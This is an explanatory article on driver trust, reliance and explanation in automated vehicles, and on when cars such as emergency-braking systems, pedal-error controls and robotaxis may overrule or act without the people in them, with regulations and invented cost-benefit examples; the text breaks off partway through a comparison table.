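# Trust between people and automated vehicles, and what explainable AI can and cannot do for it

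## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean in an automated car?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which a computer system does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. The term covers ordinary cars that keep their speed and lane while the driver supervises, as well as robotaxis, the driverless cars that Waymo and other companies run for hire in certain cities. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in automation for decades, at first mostly in aircraft, ships and factories, where operators sometimes relied too much on a machine and sometimes refused to use it. Explainable AI (XAI) is a younger field that develops methods for giving people reasons for what an AI system did or will do. Many researchers hope that such reasons will help people trust an automated vehicle as much as it deserves.

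Suppose a driver presses the accelerator to pass a van that is slowing down to turn, and her car brakes hard. The dashboard shows no message, and she cannot tell from the road why the car braked. The radar may have picked up something beyond the van, or the software may have misjudged the van. The car has overridden her, meaning that it replaced her control input with its own. Her trust is what she now expects of the car in similar situations, and her reliance is whether she leaves the braking to it. The car's trustworthiness is how well it actually brakes in such situations. An explanation would be a stated reason for the braking.

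### Who drives, who watches and who steps in

Which driving tasks a person may leave to the car depends on the kind of automation that is switched on. The usual classification has six levels. It comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, published by SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level and SAE name | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who must step in | Example |
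|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | A car with emergency braking only |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Driver, with the system either steering or controlling speed | Driver | Driver, at any moment | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver, at any moment, with or without a warning | Ford BlueCruise, GM Super Cruise |
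| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System, within stated conditions | System | User, when the system issues a request | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System, within stated conditions | System | System | Waymo robotaxis |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System, in all conditions | System | System | None in service |

Driver assistance, in the broad sense, covers Levels 1 and 2, where a human must supervise the automation at all times, although SAE uses the name only for Level 1. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task within its stated conditions. At Level 3, a person must still be ready for a takeover, which means resuming control of the vehicle. *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, a trade report by Inside Autonomous Vehicles on the 2021 text, reports that the user may get a few seconds'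 notice or more.

A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can move between levels during a trip. It also describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever that person actually does. Under ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international edition of the standard, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. The standard leaves automatic emergency braking out of the levels because it intervenes for a moment and does not drive on a sustained basis. A car can therefore override its driver even at a low level of automation, and the car that braked against its driver may have been at Level 0.

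The boundaries are less clear in practice. ISO/SAE exclude lane keeping assistance for the same reason as emergency braking, whereas *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) places it at Level 1. They probably differ because the name can mean either a brief nudge away from the lane marking or continuous steering along the middle of the lane. Kim and colleagues mean the second. They also point out that SAE intended the levels as labels for different arrangements, "nominal rather than ordinal", and that people still read them as a ranking with the best car at the top.

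No new edition had changed the levels by September 2026. ISO/SAE opened a revision project in August 2023, now at the committee draft stage, and the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE text as current, though under review. Meanwhile, some carmakers are moving away from Level 3. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz will probably withdraw Drive Pilot from two models. The systems were expensive and worked only on some roads in good conditions, and at Level 3 the manufacturer takes on liability. Carmakers are instead promoting "Level 2+", a trade label for advanced, often hands-free assistance in which the driver stays responsible.

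Kim and colleagues warn that users may struggle to tell a hands-free Level 2 system, which requires them to watch the road, from a Level 3 system, which does not. They cite a finding by Harms and colleagues that 92 per cent of consumers in Europe thought many brands were already selling self-driving cars, at a time when no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market.

### Trust and reliance

Trust, in this field, is a person's expectation that the vehicle will do what is needed in a situation where the person could be harmed. The idea comes from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which supplies the definition most researchers use. It describes trust as an attitude towards an agent, human or machine, that can help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The vulnerability is essential. Letting a car radio tune itself takes little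 trust because a mistake would harm no one.

Reliance is behaviour, specifically whether the driver leaves the task to the vehicle. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. A driver may trust her lane-centring system but leave it off because her exit is a kilometre away. Another, tired after a night shift, may leave the steering to a system he trusts little. Lee and See list workload and confidence in one's own skill among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. A questionnaire about trust may therefore not match a record of what the driver did, even when both are accurate.

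Human-factors researchers call it "misuse" when people rely on automation that is not up to the task, and "disuse" when they reject automation that could do it. Lee and See recall pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. They also recall the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

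Trust calibration, the match between a person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, separates these cases from sensible use. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust in highly automated driving as trust that corresponds exactly to the system's capabilities and actual performance. Some researchers also use "calibration" for the process by which a driver learns to adjust their trust, so readers may need to check which meaning a study uses.

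Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity, because a single level of trust may not show how a person's trust varies. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in the machine's capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A driver with high functional specificity bases her trust in the speed control and in the lane changes on how well each works. With high temporal specificity, her trust drops when rain starts to obscure the camera's view and recovers when the rain stops.

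### Why trust that is right on average can still be dangerous

Suppose that a driver-assistance system completes 99.9 per cent of motorway merges without help, and 90 per cent of passages through roadworks. These figures are invented, as is the driver, who meets 990 merges for every 10 roadworks. The overall success rate on her routes is

0.99 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.90 ≈ 0.998,

or 99.8 per cent. She trusts the system equally in both situations, and by luck or long experience she expects exactly that rate, which means 2 failures in 1,000 encounters.

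| Situation | Encounters | Failures she expects | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges | 990 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Roadworks | 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

Her estimate of the total number of failures is almost exactly right, but her estimates for merges and roadworks are both wrong. In merges she expects twice as many failures as occur, which does little more than make her needlessly vigilant. In roadworks she expects the system to fail once in 500 passages, but it fails once in 10, so she underestimates the danger by a factor of fifty. Roadworks make up one per cent of encounters and account for half of all failures, yet she is no more alert there than anywhere else. If she could give her full attention to only ten encounters, she could expect one failure in ten roadworks, compared with a hundredth of a failure in ten merges.

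Her overall trust is already well calibrated, so better calibration would not help. She lacks resolution, meaning that her trust stays the same despite a large difference in the car's capability. Experience may not correct this. If each passage through roadworks is independent of the others, the chance of getting through ten without a failure is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent. About one driver in three would therefore finish all 1,000 encounters with no sign that roadworks are different.

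The average also depends as much on her routes as on the car. If roadworks rose to one in five encounters on her commute, overall success would fall to 97.9 per cent and the car would fail about ten times as often as she expects, even with no change to its software.

### Wrong judgment and wrong action

In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, Toshiyuki Inagaki (2011), an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, distinguishes overtrust from overreliance. Overtrust is an incorrect diagnosis, in which the driver concludes that a system is trustworthy when it is not. Overreliance is an incorrect choice of action, the decision to rely on the system because of that overtrust. The driver in the example overtrusts her car as soon as she expects it to handle the roadworks as well as it handles a merge. She overrelies on it if she then looks down at her phone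 as the cones come into view. If she keeps watching out of habit, her judgment is still wrong, but she can catch the failure.

Inagaki uses the distinction to argue that overtrust need not turn into overreliance. Adaptive cruise control runs for long stretches, so relying on it gives the driver time to do things like relax or think about the route. She also has time to step in if it performs worse than she expected. Emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, so it frees no useful time, and she can hardly correct it once it has begun. A driver would therefore gain little by relying on it and could die if it failed.

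This argument is based on incentives, without data on drivers, and it includes only the benefit available during the braking. A driver who follows other cars more closely for a whole journey, confident that the brakes will save her, benefits long before any emergency. Inagaki's definition is also narrow because it ties overreliance to overtrust, which excludes a tired driver who knows the system's limits but looks away anyway.

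### What trust rests on

A driver can form an expectation about a car from several kinds of information. Lee and See use three grounds of trust that Lee and Moray identified in 1992: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the driver is using it as they intended.

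Each ground can mislead. Inagaki gives the example of a driver who has seen the system cope with everything so far and concludes that it will cope with whatever comes, which overrates performance. A driver who never opens the manual because the details surely do not matter misjudges process. A third cannot understand what the car is doing and assumes that it must be necessary, which overrates purpose. (Inagaki's account of Lee and Moray includes a fourth ground, "foundation", the assumption that the natural and social order will hold. He sets it aside as normally satisfied in driver assistance.)

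People also use one ground for trust to draw conclusions about another. The driver whose car braked against her wishes saw one instance of its performance but had no information about the process behind it. She may reason from purpose that, because the makers built the system to prevent crashes, there must have been something in the road. Or she may conclude from the braking that the software is defective. Both conclusions go beyond what she saw, and neither lets her predict when the car will do it again. Lee and See report that trust based on several grounds can be quite stable, while trust based on only one can be volatile.

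### Explanations and readable models

An explanation is one way to supply the missing information about process. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly as information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome in a form its audience can understand. It can be a sentence, a spoken message or a picture. An engineer may want the internal values behind a braking command, while the driver may want to know only that the car detected a cyclist.

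Giving the true reason is difficult because many driving systems now learn from data. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting a very large number of numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody writes down a rule such as "brake for a cyclist within 20 metres". What the network learns about cyclists is usually spread over many weights, so an engineer can inspect every one of them and still not know why the car braked. One response is to build a model that is readable by design, such as a short set of rules or a small decision tree, whose steps a person, usually a specialist, can follow. Omeiza and colleagues do not expect laypeople to understand such models quickly, though they consider plain-language explanations easier to obtain from them. The other response is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces for a model that was not built to be readable.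 The procedure might shade the parts of a camera image that seem to have influenced the braking, or generate the sentence "The car is braking because a cyclist is ahead." "Post-hoc" describes how the explanation is produced, not when the driver receives it. Because the sentence comes from a separate procedure, there may really be a cyclist ahead even though the network braked for the shadow of a bridge. Researchers call the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the system's output its faithfulness, and a driver who reads a sensible sentence on a screen cannot judge it.

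## When does a car overrule the person in it?

A car overrules its driver when its software classifies what she is doing as a mistake. Inagaki divides these mistakes into omissions and commissions. In an omission, the driver fails to do something the situation requires, such as braking for a stopped lorry. In a commission, she does something the situation rules out, such as pulling into a lane where another car is alongside. Many other actions are allowed but not necessary, and the car has no reason to interfere with them.

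The car responds to an error of omission by carrying out the missing action, and to an error of commission by blocking or counteracting the harmful one. Some mistakes require both responses. If a driver presses the accelerator when she means to brake, the car may need to apply the brakes as well as cut the engine power to stop in time.

This classification assumes that the car has detected road conditions correctly. In the earlier example, the car braked as its driver accelerated past a van. If it had detected a real obstacle beyond the van, her acceleration was a commission. If the software was wrong about the van, she made no mistake, and the car cancelled an allowable action.

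The car can also warn the driver and leave the action to her. Inagaki would have it intervene only if she carries on anyway or if little time remains. A warning may fail because she is distracted or because she reasonably misunderstands what it is about.

Some systems alter the driver's input without opposing her. When she brakes hard on a wet road, the antilock system repeatedly eases the brake pressure so that the wheels keep turning and she can still steer. Inagaki counts this as extending the driver's abilities. The systems below go further by acting in her place or against her input.

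### Hard and soft protection

Inagaki calls an intervention hard protection if the driver cannot override it, and soft protection if she can. A car with hard protection against speeding would hold her to the limit however hard she pressed the accelerator. With soft protection, she could exceed the limit by pressing firmly.

A driver's freedom also depends on whether she can switch the system off beforehand and whether she has time to cancel an intervention. An off switch in a menu does not make an intervention soft, because she cannot search through menus while the car is braking. A right to cancel is of little use if the intervention is over before she has understood it. Protection that is nominally soft may therefore be close to hard in practice.

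### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking mainly intervenes when the driver fails to act. UNECE, the United Nations commission that issues vehicle regulations for many countries, sets the requirements for cars and light vans in Regulation No. 152. The system must detect a possible collision ahead, warn the driver and brake to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

*Automatic Emergency Brake System*, a University of the Bundeswehr Munich web page on tests with drivers, describes the usual sequence. The car first warns the driver with a light or sound, then brakes briefly and lightly to get her attention, and finally brakes with full force. If a hazard appears suddenly, the car can skip the first two steps.

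While the system brakes, it disables the accelerator so that the engine does not work against the brakes. If the driver's foot is still on the accelerator, she moves forward as the car slows, and her weight pushes the pedal further down. She may not notice, and the car would leap forward when the brakes released and the pedal worked again. After a number of trials, designers began to require the driver to deliberately move her foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before driving on.

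Pressing the accelerator does not reliably cancel emergency braking. Regulation No. 152 does let the driver interrupt it with a positive action that shows she is aware of the emergency, such as operating the indicator or pressing the accelerator all the way to the floor ("kick-down"). The carmaker specifies which actions count, so what works in one car may not work in another.

The driver also has very little time to override emergency braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h and slowing by 9 metres per second every second stops in about a second and a half. A driver who needs a second to react has half a second left to change the outcome. Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, a national programme that began in 1991, adopted the guideline that drivers should be able to override any assistance system while it is operating. Emergency braking can meet that guideline and still leave the driver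 almost no chance to intervene.

The conditions under which a driver can interrupt automatic braking are still under discussion. The *UN Regulation No. 152* page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a French submission from September 2025 on false activation and driver intervention.

Emergency braking is compulsory in much of the world, though the dates differ. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, reports in *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* that EU law required it in every new car by 2024. Japan has extended the requirement to models already in production. The extension was due to take effect on 1 September 2026, but the transport ministry (MLIT) postponed it to 1 November after an earthquake in Kumamoto disrupted suppliers, as it announced in *熊本地震を踏まえた 自動車の安全・環境基準の適用延期* (2026). Australia's Department of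 Infrastructure has drafted a new edition of the country's own rule for consultation, *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), which reproduces the UN text.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

Emergency braking works on a car already moving towards something. Pedal error is a different danger, as when a driver in a car park means to brake but presses the accelerator and drives into a wall. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to make this mistake. In British crash data, seven out of eight such cases involved automatic cars, which have no clutch pedal.

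Japan proposed the rule that became UN Regulation No. 175 on "acceleration control for pedal error". It entered into force on 23 June 2025, and the United Nations treaty record (2024) lists 59 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States, China and Canada are not listed. Parties that apply a UN regulation accept vehicles approved under it, but each government decides separately whether to require the equipment.

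The system detects obstacles close to the car and limits the engine's output if the driver suddenly presses the accelerator hard while one is in the way. MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), an official Japanese summary, sets out the test. The tester pushes the accelerator to the floor with the car standing 1.0 metre from an obstacle, then does the same from 1.5 metres. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent slower than it would have been going with no obstacle to trigger the system.

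Which limit matters depends on how powerful the car is. Suppose that a small car gains speed at a constant 3 metres per second every second. Over 1.5 metres it would reach

√(2 × 3 × 1.5) = 3 metres per second,

or 10.8 km/h. The 30 per cent rule brings this down to about 7.6 km/h, which is already below the cap. A powerful electric car that accelerates twice as hard would reach 15.3 km/h. For this car the cap of 8 km/h is the stricter limit, and the system must cut the speed by almost half. Because the energy of a crash grows with the square of the speed, the small car hits the wall with about half the energy it would otherwise have had, and the electric car with little more than a quarter. Either car may still hit the wall and pass.

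This is a clear case of a machine overriding a driver's action. Pressing harder cannot cancel the function, because a pedal pressed to the floor is the input the system has to resist. At that moment it works as hard protection against the accelerator, although the driver can end the danger by lifting her foot or braking. The regulation also requires the car to show the driver when the function is switched off and to meet conditions for turning it on again.

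If the driver meant to brake but pressed the accelerator, a car that overrides the pedal does roughly what she wanted. But the car has to infer her intention from the pedal and the obstacle, and it can be wrong. A driver who wants to push through a snowdrift may press the accelerator in much the same way.

An amended version, the "01 series", has been in force since 11 January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Entry into force* (2026). It also covers light goods vehicles and adds a test in which the car is already creeping forward, as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. This test is less strict, because a car can hit the obstacle and still pass if the system has begun to restrain the acceleration by the moment of impact. Japan's own rules add pedestrians to the vehicles and walls that the system must recognise, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！* (2026).

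The original requirement applies to new Japanese models from September 2028 and to imported ones from September 2029. The stricter version applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. South Korea will require similar devices in new cars from 2029, as Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029* reports.

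The rule may be too narrow to cover many real accidents. Transport Canada (2026) examined the recorded data from 14 crashes in which drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, and found that the current criteria would not have required the system to intervene in any of them. UN working-party minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs differ slightly. They record a November 2025 presentation of 14 such crashes, of which "only a few" would have triggered the system. Either way, the rule would not have guaranteed help for most of these drivers. Fourteen crashes are too few to estimate a national rate, and a carmaker may build a system that intervenes more readily than the rule requires.

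Transport Canada also put three 2025 models, from Tesla, Subaru and Toyota, through the UN procedure and through recreations of six of the real crashes. It plans further research where it suspects gaps, covering obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, pedals pressed at different speeds and to different depths, how walls appear to radar, and tests for false alarms. Broadening the conditions that trigger the system would let it respond to more accidents, but also give it more opportunities to stop a driver who knows what she is doing.

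### Speed assistance

Intelligent speed assistance compares the car's speed with the legal limit and prompts the driver to slow down when she exceeds it. The detailed EU rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021). Carmakers may choose from several kinds of feedback, and most of them do not overrule anyone. The draft that ETSC reviewed listed four:

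- a visual warning followed by a sound
- a visual warning followed by an accelerator that vibrates or pushes back
- an accelerator that pushes back without any other warning
- a speed control function, which acts on the car's speed itself

A warning sound doesn't change the driver's input. A pedal that pushes back makes speeding more tiring, but the engine still responds to the pedal's position. Only speed control overrides the driver's input. In the version that the European Transport Safety Council considers the most effective, the system cuts engine power once the car reaches the speed limit, even if the driver's foot hasn't moved.

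This speed assistance is a soft protection against an act of commission, in this case speeding, because the driver can restore power by pressing the accelerator further. EU law requires every type of speed assistance to allow an override and to let the driver switch it off for the rest of the journey. The European Commission describes the driver as "always in full control of the driving speed". She also has plenty of time to override the system, because an intervention can last as long as she would otherwise speed, and a wrong speed limit in the car's database seldom requires her to react within a second.

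A driver may learn the wrong lesson from pressing the accelerator harder, because its effect depends on the situation. When speed assistance has cut the power, pressing harder restores the driver's control. During emergency braking it may do nothing, and in front of a wall it may cause the car to intervene.

### Emergency steering and stopping for an unresponsive driver

Emergency lane keeping is the most common form of emergency steering. A camera tracks the edge of the lane. If the car drifts towards it and the driver has not indicated, the system warns her and then brings the car back by turning the wheels or braking the wheels on one side. Usually the system is correcting for her failure to steer, but it can also counteract her steering if she is actively turning into the path of another vehicle.

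When emergency lane keeping intervenes, the driver feels it through the steering wheel and can resist it directly. UN steering rules require that a driver be able to override assisted steering at any time by a deliberate action, in practice a firm turn of the wheel. This is soft protection, although the correction lasts only a moment and a startled driver may have little time to judge it. Emergency lane keeping belongs to the same EU package as emergency braking and speed assistance. In January 2026 Japan amended its national rules to adopt UN Regulation No. 178, which covers emergency lane keeping.

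A car may also have to respond when its driver does nothing, perhaps because she has fallen asleep or become ill. Some driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed can then stop the car. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, governs the approval of systems that combine steering and speed control, which it calls driver control assistance.

When sensors detect that the driver's hands have left the wheel or her eyes have left the road, the car gives a warning to pay attention, followed by stronger warnings. If she still does not respond, it slows down with its hazard lights flashing and stops in its own lane or, on some models, at the side of the road.

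The car has hardly any human input to overrule here, because it is responding to the lack of input. The driver can also easily cancel the stop, since taking hold of the wheel shows that she can respond and removes the car's reason for stopping against her will. A car slowing gently from 100 km/h, at 2 metres per second every second, takes about 14 seconds and 190 metres to stop, compared with 3 seconds and 43 metres at the emergency braking rate used above. The gentler stop gives the driver more time to recover and following traffic more time to react, but the car travels further without a functioning driver.

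### Cars without driver controls

All these systems are designed for cars in which someone has pedals and a steering wheel. Tesla's Cybercab has neither. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reports that the company put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin, Texas, in 2026. Robotaxis from Zoox, which Amazon owns, also lack driver controls. Waymo, which operates in 14 cities, adapts conventional cars, so they still have a steering wheel, though passengers are not supposed to touch it.

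The two purpose-built vehicles reached American roads by different legal routes. Many federal safety standards are designed for vehicles with human drivers and regulate parts such as brake pedals and mirrors. Zoox obtained an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the first of its kind, which allows it to run its vehicles in Las Vegas and charge for rides. Tesla itself certified that the Cybercab complies with the standards.

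NHTSA responded to the launch by opening an audit query into the process and data behind that certification, which covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. It wants to know whether Tesla assumed that certain standards don't apply to this kind of car. An audit query is a request for evidence, not a finding that the company broke the rules. Meanwhile, NHTSA is rewriting the standards to remove what it calls "unnecessary barriers" to purpose-built robotaxis.

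A passenger in a driverless car does not steer or brake, so the car has no control input to override, as it might with a driver. She chooses a destination and can make requests. In a Waymo, for example, she can ask the car to pull over before the end of the trip, or contact a support worker through the car or her phone. If she wants to get out immediately while the car is in the middle lane of a busy road, it will keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop.

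A robotaxi passenger gives up more control than a driver whose car briefly intervenes. A driver who disagrees with emergency braking regains control within seconds. A robotaxi passenger who thinks the car is about to make a dangerous turn cannot brake or steer, and a request to pull over takes effect too slowly to prevent the turn.

### Remote assistance

When a driverless car meets something its software cannot resolve, a human worker elsewhere can help. SAE's J3016 distinguishes remote driving, in which the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, from remote assistance, in which the person supplies information or advice and the automated system keeps driving.

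Waymo has publicly described its remote assistance, which it calls "fleet response." If traffic cones make it unclear which lane is closed, for example, the car's software sends a request to a worker, who can look at images from the car's cameras and a model of its surroundings. The worker can answer a question, mark a lane as closed or propose a path. The software weighs the answer against what its own sensors detect, and by Waymo's account it stays in control of the car throughout, so it can reject the advice.

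Suppose a worker reports that a lane is open just as a pedestrian steps into it. The worker's pictures may arrive late or show too little, and a car that simply obeyed could hit the pedestrian. But a car that can overrule the worker may also do so wrongly. If its software mistakes a drifting plastic bag for a solid object, the car may keep blocking the road even after the worker correctly advises it to continue.

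A car that refuses advice is not overriding anyone in the strict sense, because advice is not a control input. It would be overriding a remote driver if it ignored the driver pressing a brake pedal. Remote assistance also cannot serve as an emergency brake. A Level 4 car must be able to stop without human help, since the connection may fail and a worker who has just received a request needs time to understand the scene.

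### The systems compared

The table gives each system's position in October 2026. "Soft" and "hard" refer to what the person can do during the intervention.

| System | Human input overruled | Duration | Can the person cancel it? | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Failure to brake, or continued acceleration | A few seconds at most | Soft by rule, close to hard in practice; an ordinary press of the accelerator may do nothing | Compulsory on new cars in the EU; in Japan, due to cover models already in production from 1 November |
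| Pedal-error control | Sudden, hard pressing of the accelerator near an obstacle | Moments | Hard against the accelerator in the test; the driver can lift her foot or brake | UN Regulation No. 175 in force; compulsory for new models in Japan from 2028, and in South Korea from 2029 |
| Speed assistance with speed control | Acceleration beyond the limit | As long as the driver would otherwise speed | Soft; she presses the accelerator further or switches the system off for the journey | Some form of speed assistance compulsory on new cars in the EU, but carmakers may choose warnings instead |
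| Emergency lane keeping | Failure to steer, or steering towards danger | Moments | Soft; she turns the wheel firmly | Compulsory on new cars in the EU; Japan adopted the UN rule in January |
| Stop for an unresponsive driver | None; the driver has stopped responding | Several seconds or longer | Soft; she resumes control | UN Regulation No. 171 governs approval of the assistance systems concerned |
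| Robotaxi without driver controls | None; the passenger can only make requests | The whole trip | She can ask for an early stop, and the software chooses where | Zoox has a US exemption for Las Vegas; NHTSA is auditing Tesla's certification of the Cybercab |

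## Should the car ever have the last word?

Drivers have traditionally had final authority over their cars, meaning they could override anything the equipment did. Automatic emergency braking and pedal-error control weaken that authority. Whether cars should weaken it depends partly on why drivers should have it at all.

### The case for the driver

The usual argument for giving the driver the last word is that she is responsible for the safety of the car, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for something they cannot control. She must therefore be able to command the car, including its automatic systems. Aviation researchers such as Charles Billings made this a principle of "human-centred automation", an approach to design in which machines assist and the responsible human stays in command. Another premise is that the car's software can misread the scene, for example by mistaking a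 shadow for a lorry, so someone has to be able to correct it.

The 1968 United Nations Convention on Road Traffic makes the first argument law. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Article 13 requires the driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances".

By 2010 this wording had begun to conflict with the technical rules for new cars. One proposal was to treat any vehicle approved under UN regulations as compatible with the treaty. France and Germany objected in a position paper, UNECE's *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic, 1968, and the Vehicle Technical* (2010). They wrote that even a system that overrode the driver would comply under such a clause, which they called "unacceptable". They would accept emergency overrides only if the system acted in line with the driver's wishes, and only at the last moment,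 when the driver could no longer do what was needed.

Four years later both governments joined Belgium, Italy and Austria in proposing a similar clause, according to the Dutch government's treaty series. It became Article 8(5bis), which appears in the consolidated text in the Dutch government's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (1968). A system that influences driving now counts as compatible with driver control if it meets the international technical rules, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The treaty therefore no longer requires that the driver be able to cancel every approved intervention. This resolves the legal conflict but doesn't settle whether the driver should have the last word.

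### When the driver has no time to act

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that a machine must sometimes take authority without being asked. They point out that people tend to blame an operator who failed to act, even if she had almost no time. Formal authority that she had too little time to use is a poor reason to hold her responsible. She could not have controlled the outcome in those few seconds, so the argument from responsibility loses its force for that period.

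Drivers misread scenes too. A driver may fail to notice that the car ahead is braking, notice it but misjudge how hard, or wrongly expect it to speed up again. Even if she understands the situation perfectly, she may not be able to move her foot in time.

To compare a warning with automatic braking, Inagaki and Sheridan use a simple probability model. When the danger is real and the driver is not braking, the chance that automatic braking prevents the crash is

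P(car detects the danger) × P(car detects that she is not braking).

A warning depends on the same two probabilities as automatic braking, and also on the probability that the driver responds in time. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.7 for the three, automatic braking prevents 94 per cent of these crashes and a warning prevents 66 per cent. The same reasoning applies when a driver starts to change lanes into the path of a faster car. Hard protection, which the driver cannot override, works whenever the car has assessed the situation correctly, while soft protection, such as a stiffer steering wheel, works only if the driver also gives up the manoeuvre.

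In the model, false interventions are equally likely whether the car warns, resists or blocks, but their effects differ. A needless warning is annoying. A driver can push through a stiffened steering wheel, but a hard block prevents her from making a safe lane change, and needless emergency braking may cause the car behind to hit her. The car could make fewer mistakes by waiting for more sensor data, but a late warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Lane changes are especially difficult because the car has to predict her intention early, for example from her glances at the mirror.

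Automatic action does better in the model partly because the model assumes that automatic braking always prevents the crash. The model also doesn't determine how many false interventions are acceptable for each crash prevented.

### A rule for intervening

We can weigh the two with a simple rule. Suppose a car detects an apparent danger. Let q be the probability that the danger is real, h the probability that the driver would cope with a real danger alone, and e the probability that the intervention prevents the crash if she would not cope. Let M be the harm from a crash and F the harm from a false intervention, measured in the same unit.

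Intervening prevents a crash only if the danger is real, the driver would have failed and the intervention works. The expected saving is therefore q(1 − h)eM. The danger is unreal with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)F. The car should intervene when

q(1 − h)eM > (1 − q)F.

This assumes that intervening does no harm when the danger is real and the driver would have coped.

The rule helps explain why emergency systems act late. As a collision gets closer, the sensors have more evidence and the driver has less time, so q rises and h falls. Both changes favour intervening, but e also falls because there is less road left to stop in.

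In an invented example, a car makes 1.8 true interventions per 100,000 km. Drivers would have coped with half of those dangers (h = 0.5), and the intervention prevents 80 per cent of the remaining crashes (e = 0.8). The car therefore prevents 1.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.72 crashes per 100,000 km.

| False interventions per 100,000 km | Share of interventions that are true (q) | A crash must cost more than |
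|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 1.4F |
| 20 | 8% | 20 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 28F |

With 20 false interventions, about eleven of every twelve interventions are false. Under the rule, the system is still worth having if a crash is more than 28 times as bad as a false intervention, which is plausible if most false interventions cause only a fright. A system can therefore be worth having even when nearly every intervention its driver sees is false.

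The result depends heavily on F, which has to include rare but serious consequences. If one false braking in 50 caused a rear-end crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, F would be at least M/50, and the system with 20 false interventions could still pass. If one in 20 did, the system would fail, because M would then be at most 20F.

Regulators have also worried that drivers will stop watching the road if the car always rescues them. Inagaki reported in 2011 that this concern had led designers in Japan to limit emergency braking to softening collisions, even when it might have prevented them. In the example, drivers without the system would have 0.9 crashes per 100,000 km from these dangers, and drivers with it would have 0.18. If drivers relied on the system so completely that they never handled a danger themselves, the figure would rise to 0.36, still less than half the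 rate without it. But these figures count only the dangers that the car detects. Drivers who have stopped watching could also crash because of dangers it misses, and those crashes could cancel the gain.

People who think the driver should always have the final say may object to this calculation because it treats overruling her as a drawback to weigh rather than a violation of her right to decide. Their objection is strongest when the driver risks only herself, but most driving also endangers pedestrians and people in other cars, who never agreed to depend on her judgment.

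### When the driver should be able to cancel

Letting the driver cancel an intervention, as soft protection does, helps if she cancels the false ones and leaves the true ones alone. Let c be the probability that she cancels a false intervention in time to avoid its whole cost. Let w be the probability that she cancels a true one that would have prevented a crash. Soft protection is better than hard protection when

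(1 − q)cF > q(1 − h)ewM.

The next table continues the invented example and assumes that a crash costs 100 times as much as a false intervention. The last two columns give the net benefit per 100,000 km in units of F.

| Situation | False interventions | c | w | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many false interventions, time to judge | 20 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 52 | 56.8 |
| Many false interventions, almost no time | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 52 | 49.4 |
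| Few false interventions, time to judge | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 71 | 64.4 |

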